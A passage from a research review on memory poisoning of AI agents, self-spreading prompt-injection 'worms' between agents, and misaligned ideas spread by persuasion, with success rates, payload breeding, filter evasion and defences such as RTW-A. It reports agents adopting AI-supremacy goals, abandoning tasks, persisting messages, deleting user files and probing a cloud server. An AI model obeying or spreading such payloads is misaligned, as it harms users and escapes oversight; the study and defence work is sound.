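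Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to three features of Hermes. Its standing instructions on what to save are more permissive, which matters most for plausible false facts, which contain no instruction to remember them. It also compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, so an attacker can easily trigger a summary. And it loads a snapshot of its memory at the start of every session, whereas the OpenClaw agent they tested had to call a search tool. OpenClaw's MEMORY.md now loads without a search in private sessions, so a payload that got into it might influence the agent more than payloads did in the OpenClaw tests.

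The two agents differ in many ways, so comparing them can't separate the effect of each feature. Zang and colleagues separately varied the number of entries that a search returns. PipePoison succeeded in 34% to 39% of cases with one entry and in 67% to 73% with five. Returning more than five added little.

According to Dash and colleagues, these same settings also help agents with long tasks. An agent can't use a preference it never saved, and a broad search is more likely to include an old note that matters. Restricting what an agent saves and retrieves therefore makes its memory somewhat less useful. MPBench is limited because it used only one model and, for email, web pages and chat, presented the payload as a labelled block of outside data instead of letting the agent fetch it.

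### Influence over many sessions

Most of these experiments test a payload in a single later session, but a deployed agent keeps working and changing its memory. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues follow one payload through sequences of 3 to 60 sessions, with tasks involving office work, travel, banking and a chat service. The payload appears once, at the end of a tool result, and after that it can affect the agent only through memory.

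Of the 155 sequences, 93 draw all their tasks from one domain and 31 alternate between domains. The other 31 repeat the alternating sequences, but with a memory that already contains the record of about 48 ordinary conversations.

Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. They used plain payloads and payloads that another model had improved for each system in a separate test environment. The results below are for sequences in one domain. In each cell, the first figure is for plain payloads and the second is for improved ones.

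| Memory system | Payload written | Later sessions that retrieve it | Later sessions that act on it | Sequences with at least one such action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99%, 98% | 90%, 93% | 21%, 44% | 46%, 71% |
| Graphiti | 98%, 100% | 33%, 31% | 8%, 9% | 25%, 30% |
| Letta | 99%, 96% | 65%, 72% | 15%, 46% | 17%, 51% |
| Mem0 | 61%, 77% | 57%, 72% | 8%, 21% | 15%, 40% |
| Memora | 98%, 99% | 86%, 93% | 20%, 30% | 39%, 67% |

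Four of the systems stored almost every payload but produced very different behaviour. Graphiti keeps a session's text but returns short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking case, it stored the payload word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it. A text can therefore survive intact in a carrier and have no effect because no session reads it.

The last two columns are almost equal for Letta, so a payload that worked at all worked in nearly every later session of that sequence. Letta has a core memory that it shows to the agent every time. With A-MEM and Memora, payloads influenced more sequences, but less regularly within each one.

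In the mixed sequences, four systems acted on the payload less often as more sessions passed, while Letta's rate stayed at about 15% even after more than 30 sessions. This ranking changed when about 48 of the earlier conversations were already in memory. Letta's agents then never acted on a payload in a later session, and they retrieved one in only 8% of those sessions. Memora's agents acted on the payload in only about 5% of later sessions, but they did so at least once in 45% of the sequences. An attacker who needs the agent to make a single bank transfer would care more about the 45% figure.

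A delay between writing and use also makes attacks harder to notice. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary that examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks. Some changed the agent's behaviour gradually, and others took effect only after a trigger. Both kinds could pass tests that checked each step separately, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. A developer who sees nothing wrong when an agent reads a hostile page therefore hasn't ruled out an attack.

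### Defences at writing and retrieval

The simplest defence is a warning in the system prompt against saving memories in response to instructions in outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a plain warning hardly helped GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of the false preferences. An automatically improved warning reduced this to 1.2%. When they let the attacker adapt the payload to the improved warning, the rate rose to 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi K2.6. Neither warning stopped the models from saving what users directly asked them to save, so the warnings appear to reduce usefulness only slightly, at least for explicit requests.

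With outside text marked as untrusted and a strict reminder added, GPT-5.5 saved 4.6% of the false preferences, while GPT-5.4 saved 69.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro saved 78.8%.

A filter checks a document before the agent reads it. Dash and colleagues tested four filters that other researchers had built against prompt injection:

| Filter | Share of attacks detected | Share of harmless inputs flagged |
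|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% |

DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more often than attacks, and CommandSans would interrupt almost half of an agent's normal reading. PromptArmor was the best of the four, but it uses a model with 70 billion parameters. Even its 1% false alarm rate could become a burden. If 100 out of 100,000 documents were hostile, it would catch about 68 and flag 999 harmless ones.

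PromptArmor detected 84% of the payloads with recognisable commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, records or procedures. After further training on memory attacks, PIGuard detected both kinds at about the same rate, but caught less than half of each. A false statement about a company's network policy may look just like a true one, so a filter can't reliably distinguish them from the text alone.

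Another approach uses the model's internal activations. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers on them, and with only 125 training documents the classifiers ranked a poisoned document above a harmless one more than 95% of the time. Only someone who runs the model can use this method, and a classifier trained for one model didn't work on another without an extra step to align the two models.

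Zang and colleagues tested eight defences at different stages against payloads they hadn't adapted to any of them. Without a defence, PipePoison succeeded in 67% to 73% of cases.

| Defence | Attack success with the defence |
|---|---|
| Filter for statistically unusual text | Little change |
| Llama Guard, a general safety filter | 59% to 63% |
| GPT-5.4 as a detector of memory attacks | 51% to 57% |
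| Instruction to distrust retrieved memories | 53% to 61% |
| A-MemGuard, which compares several lines of reasoning | 51% to 57% |
| Provenance labels that mark entries from tools as untrusted | 51% to 56% |
| Merging entries that contradict each other | 41% to 48% |
| Lower rank for old entries, after 100 unrelated sessions | 57% to 66% |
| Lower rank for old entries, after 100 related sessions | 49% to 59% |

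Provenance labels hardly changed what the searches returned. They worked by making the agent discount an entry after reading it, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. Labels also make the agent discount true information, which is most of what it learns from tools. Merging contradictory entries worked best, partly because these stores already held the correct answers. Merging would help less against a false claim about something the agent knew nothing about.

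Lowering the rank of old entries is a mild form of expiry. It was more effective when the newer entries concerned the same subject, since only those compete in the same searches. Deleting entries after a fixed time, as GitHub's Copilot does after 28 days, reduces the number of harmful actions more than the chance that any occur. If a relevant session occurs once a week and has an even chance of retrieving and obeying the payload, the chance of at least one harmful action within four weeks is about 94%. But the average number of such actions is 2, compared with 26 if the entry lasts a year. The agent also forgets useful facts that nobody has repeated within four weeks.

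Torres and colleagues combined a stricter policy for saving entries with a check on each one retrieved. They report that this sharply reduced the success of their attack with little loss of performance on assistant tasks they designed. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave each entry a trust score but had difficulty choosing the threshold, because the system rejected every entry when it was too strict and missed subtle attacks when it was too loose.

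A developer could also ask users to confirm each new memory, but a general "yes" would be poor protection. In MPBench, the type of payload that entered OpenClaw's memory most often contains an order that takes effect when the user next agrees to something. The user would need to see the exact entry and its source, and checking each one would soon become tedious if the agent saved dozens of notes a day.

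### Copies within one store

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether one text survives and influences later sessions of the same agent. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, between 42% and 89% of readers acted on a retrieved payload for related requests, which gives a first idea of how receptive models are to notes. But most of these payloads look like the user's own wishes or useful facts, so the agent can follow them while trying to do its job. The argument about misaligned values requires sessions to adopt an aim that conflicts with the job, and these rates may greatly overestimate how often that would happen.

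MemoryDojo also measures propagation, in which later sessions write further entries that contain the payload. With plain payloads, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved a payload received at least one of these later entries, depending on the memory system. With the improved payloads, the range was 37% to 63%.

This is reproduction in a limited sense. The content is too specific for an agent to have produced it independently, so the first entry very probably caused the later ones. The wording of the payload also affected how often it was copied. With Letta, for example, the share of all later sessions that received a newly written copy rose from about 15% to about 39% when Yang and colleagues used the improved version.

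The experiments didn't measure how many new entries each entry led to, so the results don't show whether a payload's copies would increase or die out. They also didn't include a test with two versions of a payload in the same store, to see whether each new entry resembled its own parent more than the other version. It therefore remains unknown whether small differences between payloads pass to their copies.

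In these studies, cumulative selection happens on the attacker's side, before the victim reads anything. The programs that improve payloads do so by selective breeding. They write new versions from earlier ones, test them and keep those that work best. In the victim's memory, the finished payload has so far only produced more entries for the same agent. To reach a different agent, it would have to get into an email, a shared file or another carrier that the second agent reads.

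## Experiments with attacks that copy themselves between agents

An agent that obeys a poisoned memory may misdirect its user's invoices for months without passing the poisoned text to anyone. The text reproduces only if the agent also puts it into a message or file that another agent reads, and that second agent stores it and passes it on in turn. Security researchers call self-copying text like this a worm, their word for a program that spreads between computers by itself.

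### From poisoning to reproduction

The three stages of poisoning (writing, retrieval and use) still apply, but use now has to include making a copy. Suppose that each agent holding the text writes messages or documents that agents without it read $n$ times on average. If a share $e$ of those readings involves a working copy, and a share $s$ of the agents that read a working copy store it, each holder leads to an average of

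$$m = n\,e\,s$$

new holders. The text can keep spreading only while $m$ is above 1. Whether the holders also do anything harmful doesn't enter the equation.

Two attacks from 2024 showed that hostile text can copy itself between agents. Morris II, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, targeted email assistants. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), these assistants automatically indexed incoming mail and retrieved old messages when drafting new ones, so hostile text could pass from one user's mailbox to another's. Prompt Infection, by Lee and Tiwari, spread through messages that models in a connected system sent directly to each other. Zha and Wang object that both attacks relied on text handwritten for particular applications and did not persist across sessions. The second objection fits Prompt Infection better than Morris II, because an index of old mail can carry hostile text from one session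 to the next.

### Group chats and instruction files

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a closed test system, where the agents could communicate only through a simulated chat channel. An infected agent tried to persuade a newcomer to add text to AGENTS.md. The text included a command to run at startup and a standing rule to pass the text on during ordinary conversation.

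The text could travel as a link to a web page, as a recommended skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or in the message itself. Zhang and colleagues paired each route with each of three harmful commands, which collected information about the computer, wasted its resources or fetched further orders. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. In each trial, the infected agent had up to three attempts of up to eight conversation turns each. A trial counted as a success only if the newcomer stored the text, ran the command after a restart, and passed the text on when it received a routine request in a new channel.

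| Model | Stored the text | Ran the command | Passed the text on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

The overall success rate was 63%. Attacks through skills succeeded in 82% of trials, through direct messages in 55% and through links in 51%. But the researchers had installed the skill packages beforehand, so the rate for skills may be lower when agents have to decide whether to install one. Success also depended on repeated attempts. On the first attempt, the rate ranged from 22% with Kimi-K2.5 to 62% with Minimax-M2.5.

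On all five models, more agents passed the text on than ran its command. An agent can therefore refuse to run the harmful command and still spread the text. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the shell commands that agents could run, none of the harmful commands ran, but 75% of agents still stored the text and 70% passed it on, compared with 79% and 76% without the restriction. In each of 90 further trials, the text was still in AGENTS.md after five restarts.

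OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely, because it discards any change an agent makes to AGENTS.md when the session ends. It would presumably discard useful lessons too. Zhang and colleagues found that none of 82 readable configuration files on GitHub enabled a sandbox, though people who publish their configurations may not be typical users. Written warnings in the agent's own files were much less effective. The strictest reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%.

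Hermes scans skills when an agent installs them and loads their full text only on demand. The scanner blocked the attack's original commands every time, so the researchers rewrote them. The adapted attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

Zha and Wang studied three open-source agent frameworks, whose names they withhold while the developers work on fixes. Their program searched the source code for files whose content can reach a model and found 31. The frameworks load 26 of these into the user's part of the prompt and five into the system prompt. Agents obeyed hostile text more often when it arrived in the user's part, but Zha and Wang describe compliance only as "high" or "lower" and give no rates.

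Zha and Wang's attack used files that the software reads on a schedule, so an infected agent could pass the text on without anyone writing to it first. A single message started a chain of three hops in each framework, and another three-hop chain crossed between frameworks through a shared chat channel. They report 100% compliance with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but don't give the number of attempts. The result shows that three hops are possible but gives little evidence of how often they would succeed.

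They also switched off permissions in one framework. Without messaging, the text stayed in the agent's files but couldn't spread. Turning off file writing stopped the text from persisting, though it could still spread through messages. Only removing both permissions prevented both persistence and spread, and agents without either permission can do very little work.

### Documents that people share

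An attack can spread between agents that have no common chat channel if their users exchange files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tests this in 36 simulated workplaces and social groups, each with 3 to 12 people. Every person has an OpenClaw assistant with its own private memory, and the assistants read and write documents only when their users ask. At the start, one document contains the attack. To spread, the text has to pass from that document into an assistant's MEMORY.md, then into a later document on another subject, and from there into a second assistant's memory.

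In the main version, the assistant puts the attacker's goal and a short instruction to pass it on in the new document. It then uploads the document to the attacker's server, which inserts a complete copy of the attack and returns the file. The next reader therefore gets the full attack even if the first assistant retained only the essentials.

The study ran each group twice with each of four models. Infection from the original document counts as the first hop.

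| Model | Assistants that took up the goal | Runs that reached a second hop | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Readers of an infected document that took up the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 100% |

Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended. After a statistical correction for this, the chance that a chain continued for another hop was 71% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

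The design also provides a test of heredity that the single-agent experiments lacked. The study later repeated all 36 groups with the same copying instructions but different goals, which would weaken security or falsify records. The people and tasks were the same, but the assistants took up the new goals, so the difference between the two sets of copies must have come from their parent texts. The server contributed to the copying by reinserting the goal, but the assistants had already written it into their documents from memory.

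The goals also affected how far the text spread. With the security goals, the share of runs that reached a fourth hop fell from 24% to 8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 76% to 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some versions therefore leave more copies than others because of differences in their text. However, the second set had only one run per group, and two goals never competed for the same assistants.

### What rewriting does to the copies

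Zhang and colleagues compared the three routes over longer distances by starting 30 chains for each and stopping them after five hops.

| Route | Average length of chain | Success per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Link to a web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Direct message | 3.0 hops | 74% |

A link or a skill leads every agent to the same stored text. In a direct message, a model has to write the text out again, so small changes build up. According to Zhang and colleagues, an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions for changing files became vaguer. This happened even though the infected agent asked each newcomer to show what it had stored, compared it word by word with the original and sent corrections.

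The chains apparently ran on Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model. In the single trials on that model, 99% of the agents that received the original text by direct message passed it on. A fall to 74% per hop in the chains is consistent with damage from rewriting. But the average chain would also be about 3.0 hops long if the first hop always succeeded and each later one had a 74% chance. So the average is not evidence that the text became steadily less infectious after the first rewriting.

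*Share-Borne AI Virus* found that an attack can also be lost when assistants have to remember all of it and write it out themselves. The study tested this in a version without the server, using only DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One document fully infected 21% of assistants on average, meaning they kept both the goal and the instruction to pass it on. The attack reached a second hop in 30% of runs and a fourth in 5%.

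Most of the loss came from assistants leaving the text out altogether. Assistants that held the text omitted it from 32% of the documents they wrote at the first hop and from about 65% at the next two. When they included it, they copied the instruction word for word 72% to 80% of the time. The figures for the third hop are based on only about 14 documents.

Omission reduces the number of copies but leaves the rest intact, so the differences between them can still pass to the next generation. Rewording can erase those differences without changing the number of copies.

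### Breeding text that survives a summary

Zha and Wang tried to select attack texts that still work after an agent has reworded or shortened them. One language model proposes texts, and a second summarises, paraphrases or compresses them as an agent might. A third judges whether the result would still make an agent store it, pass it on and carry out the attack, and whether it keeps any names the attack needs. The best texts then serve as the basis for further attempts.

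The selected texts kept more of their ability to persist and spread than unselected texts did, but their exact wording remained fragile. Zha and Wang publish neither the texts nor any figures for the improvement, so its size is unknown.

OpenAI has also generated self-copying text, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade press report. In June 2026, during training to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to attacks, an automated attacker called GPT-Red found prompt injections that spread through email and files. A separate test with GPT-5.5 found one that spread through several Slack messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* says that such injections "emerged" during training, but CBINEWS reports that OpenAI had made self-copying an explicit target. OpenAI knew of no case outside its training environments and expected future models to resist these attacks better after training on them.

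The search failed in the version of the shared-document attack without a server. Every variant it produced did worse than the starting text, so the researchers used the original. With the server, the search succeeded for all four models in the main test, after 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about 20% of runs were reaching a second hop. They expect a longer search would have worked, but they didn't test this.

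These searches suggest that some texts survive paraphrase better than others, and that a person running a search can select for those texts. Agents could in principle make the same selection as they pass texts along. Suppose each agent holding a text sends rewritten versions to three others, which would store any version that still works. The text dies out if 30% of the versions work ($m = 0.9$) but can spread if 40% do ($m = 1.2$).

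A breeder, however, has an advantage over a chain of agents, because the breeder keeps the winning text unchanged and makes the next variants from it, while each agent in a chain has only the previous agent's version. Robustness can build up in a chain only if the summary of a robust text is also robust. For example, a text might survive its first summary because it makes the same point five times, but the summary would then make the point only once and lose that protection. None of these studies tested whether robustness passes from a text to its paraphrases.

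Selection could instead favour texts that avoid being rewritten, such as those that consist mainly of a link. Links and skills produced the longest chains in AgentWorm, but all their copies depend on one master text. The attacker can change that text for everyone at once, while the agents' changes can hardly accumulate.

### From a few hops to an epidemic

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents. They assumed that each infected agent tries to infect $k$ others per cycle with success rate $A$, and that people clean up a share $\gamma$ of the infected agents. In their model, the infection persists if

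$$kA > \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With five contacts per cycle and 5% of infections removed, 95% to 97% of agents end up infected, depending on the model. With half of the infections removed, 37% to 58% do. With one contact per cycle, half of the infections removed and the average success rate of 63%, the outbreak dies out. The result depends heavily on the number of contacts, which Zhang and colleagues assumed. They acknowledge that human observers and ordinary chat traffic would probably slow the spread.

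*Share-Borne AI Virus* tracked outbreaks in three simulated groups of 30 assistants, starting from three infected documents. With the server's help, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90% to 100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The longest chain of infection had eight hops. Depending on the model, each assistant infected early in the simulation infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. These averages describe the simulation more than any real office, because the researchers set up the document exchange so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach everyone.

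The equation for $m$ helps separate the model's contribution from that of the surroundings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced the attacker's goal in about 85% of the documents that infected assistants wrote, and every reader of an infected document adopted the goal. Each holder would need only about 1.2 uninfected readers for the goal to keep spreading. GPT-5.6 Luna reproduced the goal about half as often, and 69% of readers adopted it, so each holder would need between three and four uninfected readers. Both reader counts are slightly too low, since some assistants keep the goal but lose the instruction to pass it on.

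Infected assistants also varied widely in how many others they infected, which averages don't show. In the three large groups, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the infections. One document written at the fifth time step directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Those 14 and the assistants infected through them accounted for 22 of that group's 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory won't end such an outbreak while the document is still in use.

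### Tainted write, exposed read, high-risk action

One way to interrupt the cycle is to check what agents write into memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a general-purpose classifier that flagged all 104 infected memories from its main attack. It also flagged all 24 sets of memories that contained harmless instructions, but only four after the researchers changed the question to whether an instruction came from someone other than the user. It flagged only one of five memories that contained a false belief without an instruction to spread it, so it can stop the text from copying itself while leaving false beliefs in place.

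Zha and Wang propose a defence that doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. It is based on the order of events:

$$t_{\text{write}} < t_{\text{read}} < t_{\text{action}}$$

First, a tainted write at time $t_{\text{write}}$ puts text from an untrusted source, or from a model that has read such a source, into a carrier. Next, an exposed read at $t_{\text{read}}$ brings the text into a model's context or into another program that acts on it. A checking program that returns only "valid" or "invalid" doesn't expose the text. Finally, at $t_{\text{action}}$, the agent takes a high-risk action, such as sending a message, running a shell command or editing a startup file. Days can pass between these steps, and each may look normal by itself. When the action puts the text where another agent will read it, the sequence can start again.

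The defence, called RTW-A, breaks the sequence at a different point for each kind of carrier:

- **Fixed instruction files:** agents can't write to them. Only an administrator can, through a separate, trusted channel.
- **Ordinary files:** agents can write to them, but the software won't show a tainted file to an agent that still has high-risk permissions.
- **Long-term memory:** new notes go into a waiting area. A program admits only notes that fit a fixed format, come from an allowed source and have a limited lifetime, which excludes free-form instructions.
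- **Web pages, emails and messages:** agents can read them, but then lose their high-risk permissions until the context is reset or a check outside the model clears the material.

For example, an agent reads a stranger's message on Monday and writes a report based on it. The software marks the report as tainted. On Tuesday, a new session with permission to send email tries to open the report, and the software blocks it. A session without high-risk permissions can open it. The mark depends on where the text came from and not on its wording, so a text bred to survive paraphrase gains no advantage.

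Zha and Wang prove a theorem that no attacker-controlled text can complete the sequence under this defence, through any series of agents or carriers. The proof has two cases. If the text comes back through a file, the software blocks the exposed read. If it arrives from outside for the first time, the software blocks the high-risk action that would follow. The proof is short because the rules directly forbid the necessary steps, so the protection depends on whether a real system satisfies the assumptions:

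- The software controls every exposed read and every high-risk action.
- Marks last across sessions and stay with a file when someone renames it.
- The system can tell which files were clean at the start.
- Everything a model writes after reading untrusted text counts as tainted, and no model can remove the mark.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy with shared repositories, because git doesn't transfer such marks by default. The receiving system would have to treat every downloaded file as untrusted. The rules also let a person approve a blocked action, in which case the guarantee depends on that person's judgement.

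Zha and Wang tested the defence on one of their three anonymous frameworks. They report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work, but they do not report how many tasks they tested or how much delay the defence added. Its rules require an agent that has just read an outside email to get approval or undergo a separate check before it can reply, which could considerably inconvenience ordinary users.

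## Experiments in which ideas spread by persuasion

An agent may also pass on a text because another agent persuaded it to. It reads an argument in an ordinary message, accepts it, writes it into its own files and later makes the same argument to the next agent. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) use the title term for ideas or goals that spread because the agents that adopt them pass them on. Their study is the closest to a direct test of heredity in agents' files. They started chains from several different texts, let agents reword the texts, erased everything except the files, and checked what remained after each hop.

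### Six agents on one project

In the first set-up, six agents share a workspace for a software project, and each has 30 turns. One agent's system prompt contains a seed, a text that sets out an idea and the drive to spread it. This agent can only send messages. The other five start without a seed. They take tasks from a common queue, write files, send each other private messages, and keep their own MEMORY.md files.

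The ideas were whale welfare, AI welfare, world dominance by one country (China, the United States or Germany) and AI supremacy over humans. Papadopoulos and colleagues class the first two as benign and the others as misaligned.

At the end, the software warns the five agents that it is about to wipe their context and gives them one more turn to write down what matters to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scores each MEMORY.md from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as infection. The researchers had also tried scoring the messages, but agents sometimes went along with the idea in conversation without adopting it.

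This score measures commitment to a cause, not resemblance to the seed. Under the scoring guide for whales, an agent that only retells the story and passes it on gets a 1. To get a 3, it has to add arguments or projects of its own. The experiment also ends before any later session reads the memory files, so it shows how an idea spreads within one session but not whether the idea survives beyond it.

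Benign ideas spread on nearly all the models tested. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers. The idea of AI supremacy spread on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents abandoned their tasks and wrote scripts to keep the message in place, and agents that had not started with the message discussed "purging" agents that hadn't joined. In 1 of 20 trials, an agent sent a command to the cloud provider's internal server.

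In another version, the sixth agent could reach only one colleague, who could reach the rest. Adoption was low because the idea usually failed to spread from that colleague to the others. Much of the spread in the fully connected group had come directly from the sixth agent.

### A chain in which only files survive

The second set-up removes this constant reinforcement. Each agent has its own isolated computer with an empty MEMORY.md and a SOUL.md, the instruction file that the software puts into the system prompt. SOUL.md holds OpenClaw's default text unless the experiment varies it. Two agents at a time can exchange messages for ten turns each. The software then wipes the context, so an infected agent starts its next conversation with only its files.

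The researchers start a chain by putting a seed into the first agent's SOUL.md. This agent then talks separately with a fixed number of clean agents. At each later hop, the newly infected agents divide the same number of conversations among themselves, each with a new clean agent. With 20 conversations per hop, for example, ten infected agents would have two each. The share of clean agents infected at each hop is an estimate of the chance that one conversation passes the text on.

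In their study of how ideas change, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured spread and content separately. To measure spread, a model judged whether a target's files contained material likely to make it pass the text on. If so, the agent continued to the next hop, regardless of what had happened to the original idea. To measure content, the researchers let the agent look through its files and then asked it questions that didn't mention the seed. In one question, a user wants tips on shutting down a group of outdated AI agents. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points according to how clearly it expressed the ideology. In some other experiments, an agent had to average at least 1 on these questions to count as infected.

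### Breeding the seeds

The researchers didn't know in advance which texts would spread, so they bred them. For the coding project, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the seed texts, and Kimi K2.5 wrote variants over about nine generations. The researchers ran four trials of each variant and scored it by the average infection score of the other agents.

Most of these seeds did poorly in the chain. The texts on German dominance and AI supremacy failed with the first target. Those on AI welfare, Chinese dominance and American dominance lasted ten hops, but the agents' answers expressed the ideology only weakly.

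The researchers developed new seed texts by testing them in the chain itself. Each generation had nine texts, and Kimi K2.5 wrote three variants of each of the best three after reading the conversations and scores. A text earned points for getting agents to spread it, for infecting the next agent and for keeping its content over two hops. Each text's score came from the best of several chains, so a mediocre text could score well by luck. Promising texts then had to pass a five-hop test, usually with 20 conversations per hop.

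The bred texts had a recognisable style, with themes of consciousness, the fear of being erased, protocols and resonance even when the subject was something else. Papadopoulos and colleagues found the same style in texts that Kimi K2.5 wrote without any breeding. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 99% of the bred texts and 96% of the unbred ones, and mentions of protocols in 93% and 85%. Several other models wrote in a similar style, though Llama 3.3 mostly did not. The style is therefore largely a cultural attractor of the models that write such texts, rather than a result of selection. Removing it tended to make misaligned ideologies spread less well, but some texts without it still spread.

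### The message fades while the copying continues

Some of the seeds bred in the chain kept their ideology mostly intact over many hops. With others, the ideology scores fell steadily while the infection rate stayed the same. In those cases, agents kept urging each other to save and share a text that no longer contained the original message.

One text on AI welfare originally asked agents to write their stance on AI rights into SOUL.md and join a "Chain of Witness". After many hops, agents were passing on a "Chain of Minds", a promise to treat the next mind as real, and the text no longer mentioned rights. Another text, on American dominance, claimed that agents depended on the American technological ecosystem. Its descendants claimed only that agents depend on the Linux computers they run on.

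Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the drift. First, agents often merged new text into the default SOUL.md rather than overwriting it. A message about AI supremacy, for example, became a description of a "resourceful and direct" helper, and both qualities come from OpenClaw's file. Second, agents retold the text in their own words, usually in a form that other agents were more likely to accept. The text therefore drifted toward the default file and the models' preferences.

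The instruction to copy lasted because the chain's design selected for it at every hop. If an agent's files no longer called for further spread, the judge removed the agent and it left no descendants. The judge did not remove agents for forgetting the ideology, so the ideology could decay like the unselected facts in Hintze's self-replicating models.

The agents appear to have inherited some content. An agent is unlikely to invent a "Chain of Minds" without having read about one, so these late texts must have come from earlier ones. They also differ from the late texts about computer infrastructure. The agents lost the political or moral claim but kept some of its setting. However, these examples are a small selection, and the two lineages ran on different models. A stricter test would start both lineages on the same model and ask the descendants of each both sets of questions.

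### Why breeding favoured exact copying

The breeding process selected texts that infected agents and kept their ideology through two hops from one agent to the next. Retelling damages the ideology, so texts did better if they persuaded agents not to retell them. The successful texts included an instruction for each agent to send at least part of the text word for word. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare the result to a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code.

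Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its whole SOUL.md with such a text. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted changes to the file more, so the texts bred on that model included requests for additional files instead, and agents shared those files verbatim.

Another group of texts, meant to prompt a specific action rather than a belief, also included demands for exact copying. One made agents create a file advertising an invented cryptocurrency. The others made agents secretly alter how the computer saved code, install a program from an unknown source, or delete the user's files. The researchers bred these texts mainly on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the texts generally worked on Gemini 3 Flash too. A text meant to make agents leak secrets never spread on Haiku.

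These texts presented the action as useful or harmless. In one conversation, an infected agent openly described the cryptocurrency text as an experiment in building a tradition and asked whether the other agent wanted to see it. The second agent said it would refuse anything deceptive, then read the text, found the idea interesting and added it to its SOUL.md. On average, infection rates fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed almost level.

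Losing variation through exact copying did not matter to the breeders, because they wanted a stable text. It would be a disadvantage for a text that had to adapt to new readers without a breeder.

### SOUL.md and other files as carriers

For the action texts, Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded where each infected agent had saved the text and what happened in its next conversations.

| Infected agent | Share of later infected agents | Passed the text on | Failed because of the infected agent | Failed because of the target |
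|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, with the seed in SOUL.md | not applicable | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, text in SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, text only in other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents with the text in files other than SOUL.md often overlooked the instruction to spread it or dismissed it as unimportant. The two groups differed mainly in whether the infected agent tried at all. Excluding conversations that failed on the infected agent's side, agents with the text in SOUL.md succeeded in about 71% of cases and the others in about 55%.

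Agents chose where to save the text, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the file. An agent that saved a text in a side file may have been less convinced by it from the start. To separate the effect of the file from that of conviction, researchers would have to randomly place the same text in SOUL.md for some agents and in another file for others. The figures also don't apply to every kind of text. In one example about AI welfare, an agent shared long documents from ordinary files, and the researchers remark that such texts can spread just as well that way.

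The average success rate for later agents follows from their shares:

$$0.88 \times 0.55 + 0.12 \times 0.17 \approx 0.50$$

An infected agent therefore has to meet about two clean agents to infect one on average. The text can spread if infected agents have more meetings than that. If every infected agent saved the text only in a side file, each would need about six meetings.

Even if each agent that holds an idea has three meetings and a 50% chance of persuading the other agent in each, an idea that starts with one agent dies out by chance about 24% of the time. Each meeting is a conversation of up to ten turns with an agent that usually has nothing else to do, and such meetings may be rare outside a laboratory.

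### Models, tasks and a warning

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts. The first agent in the chain refused the text in its own SOUL.md, deleted it and warned the other agent. Texts bred specifically against this model also failed, even when its SOUL.md was otherwise empty. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, although less so when its SOUL.md was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5.

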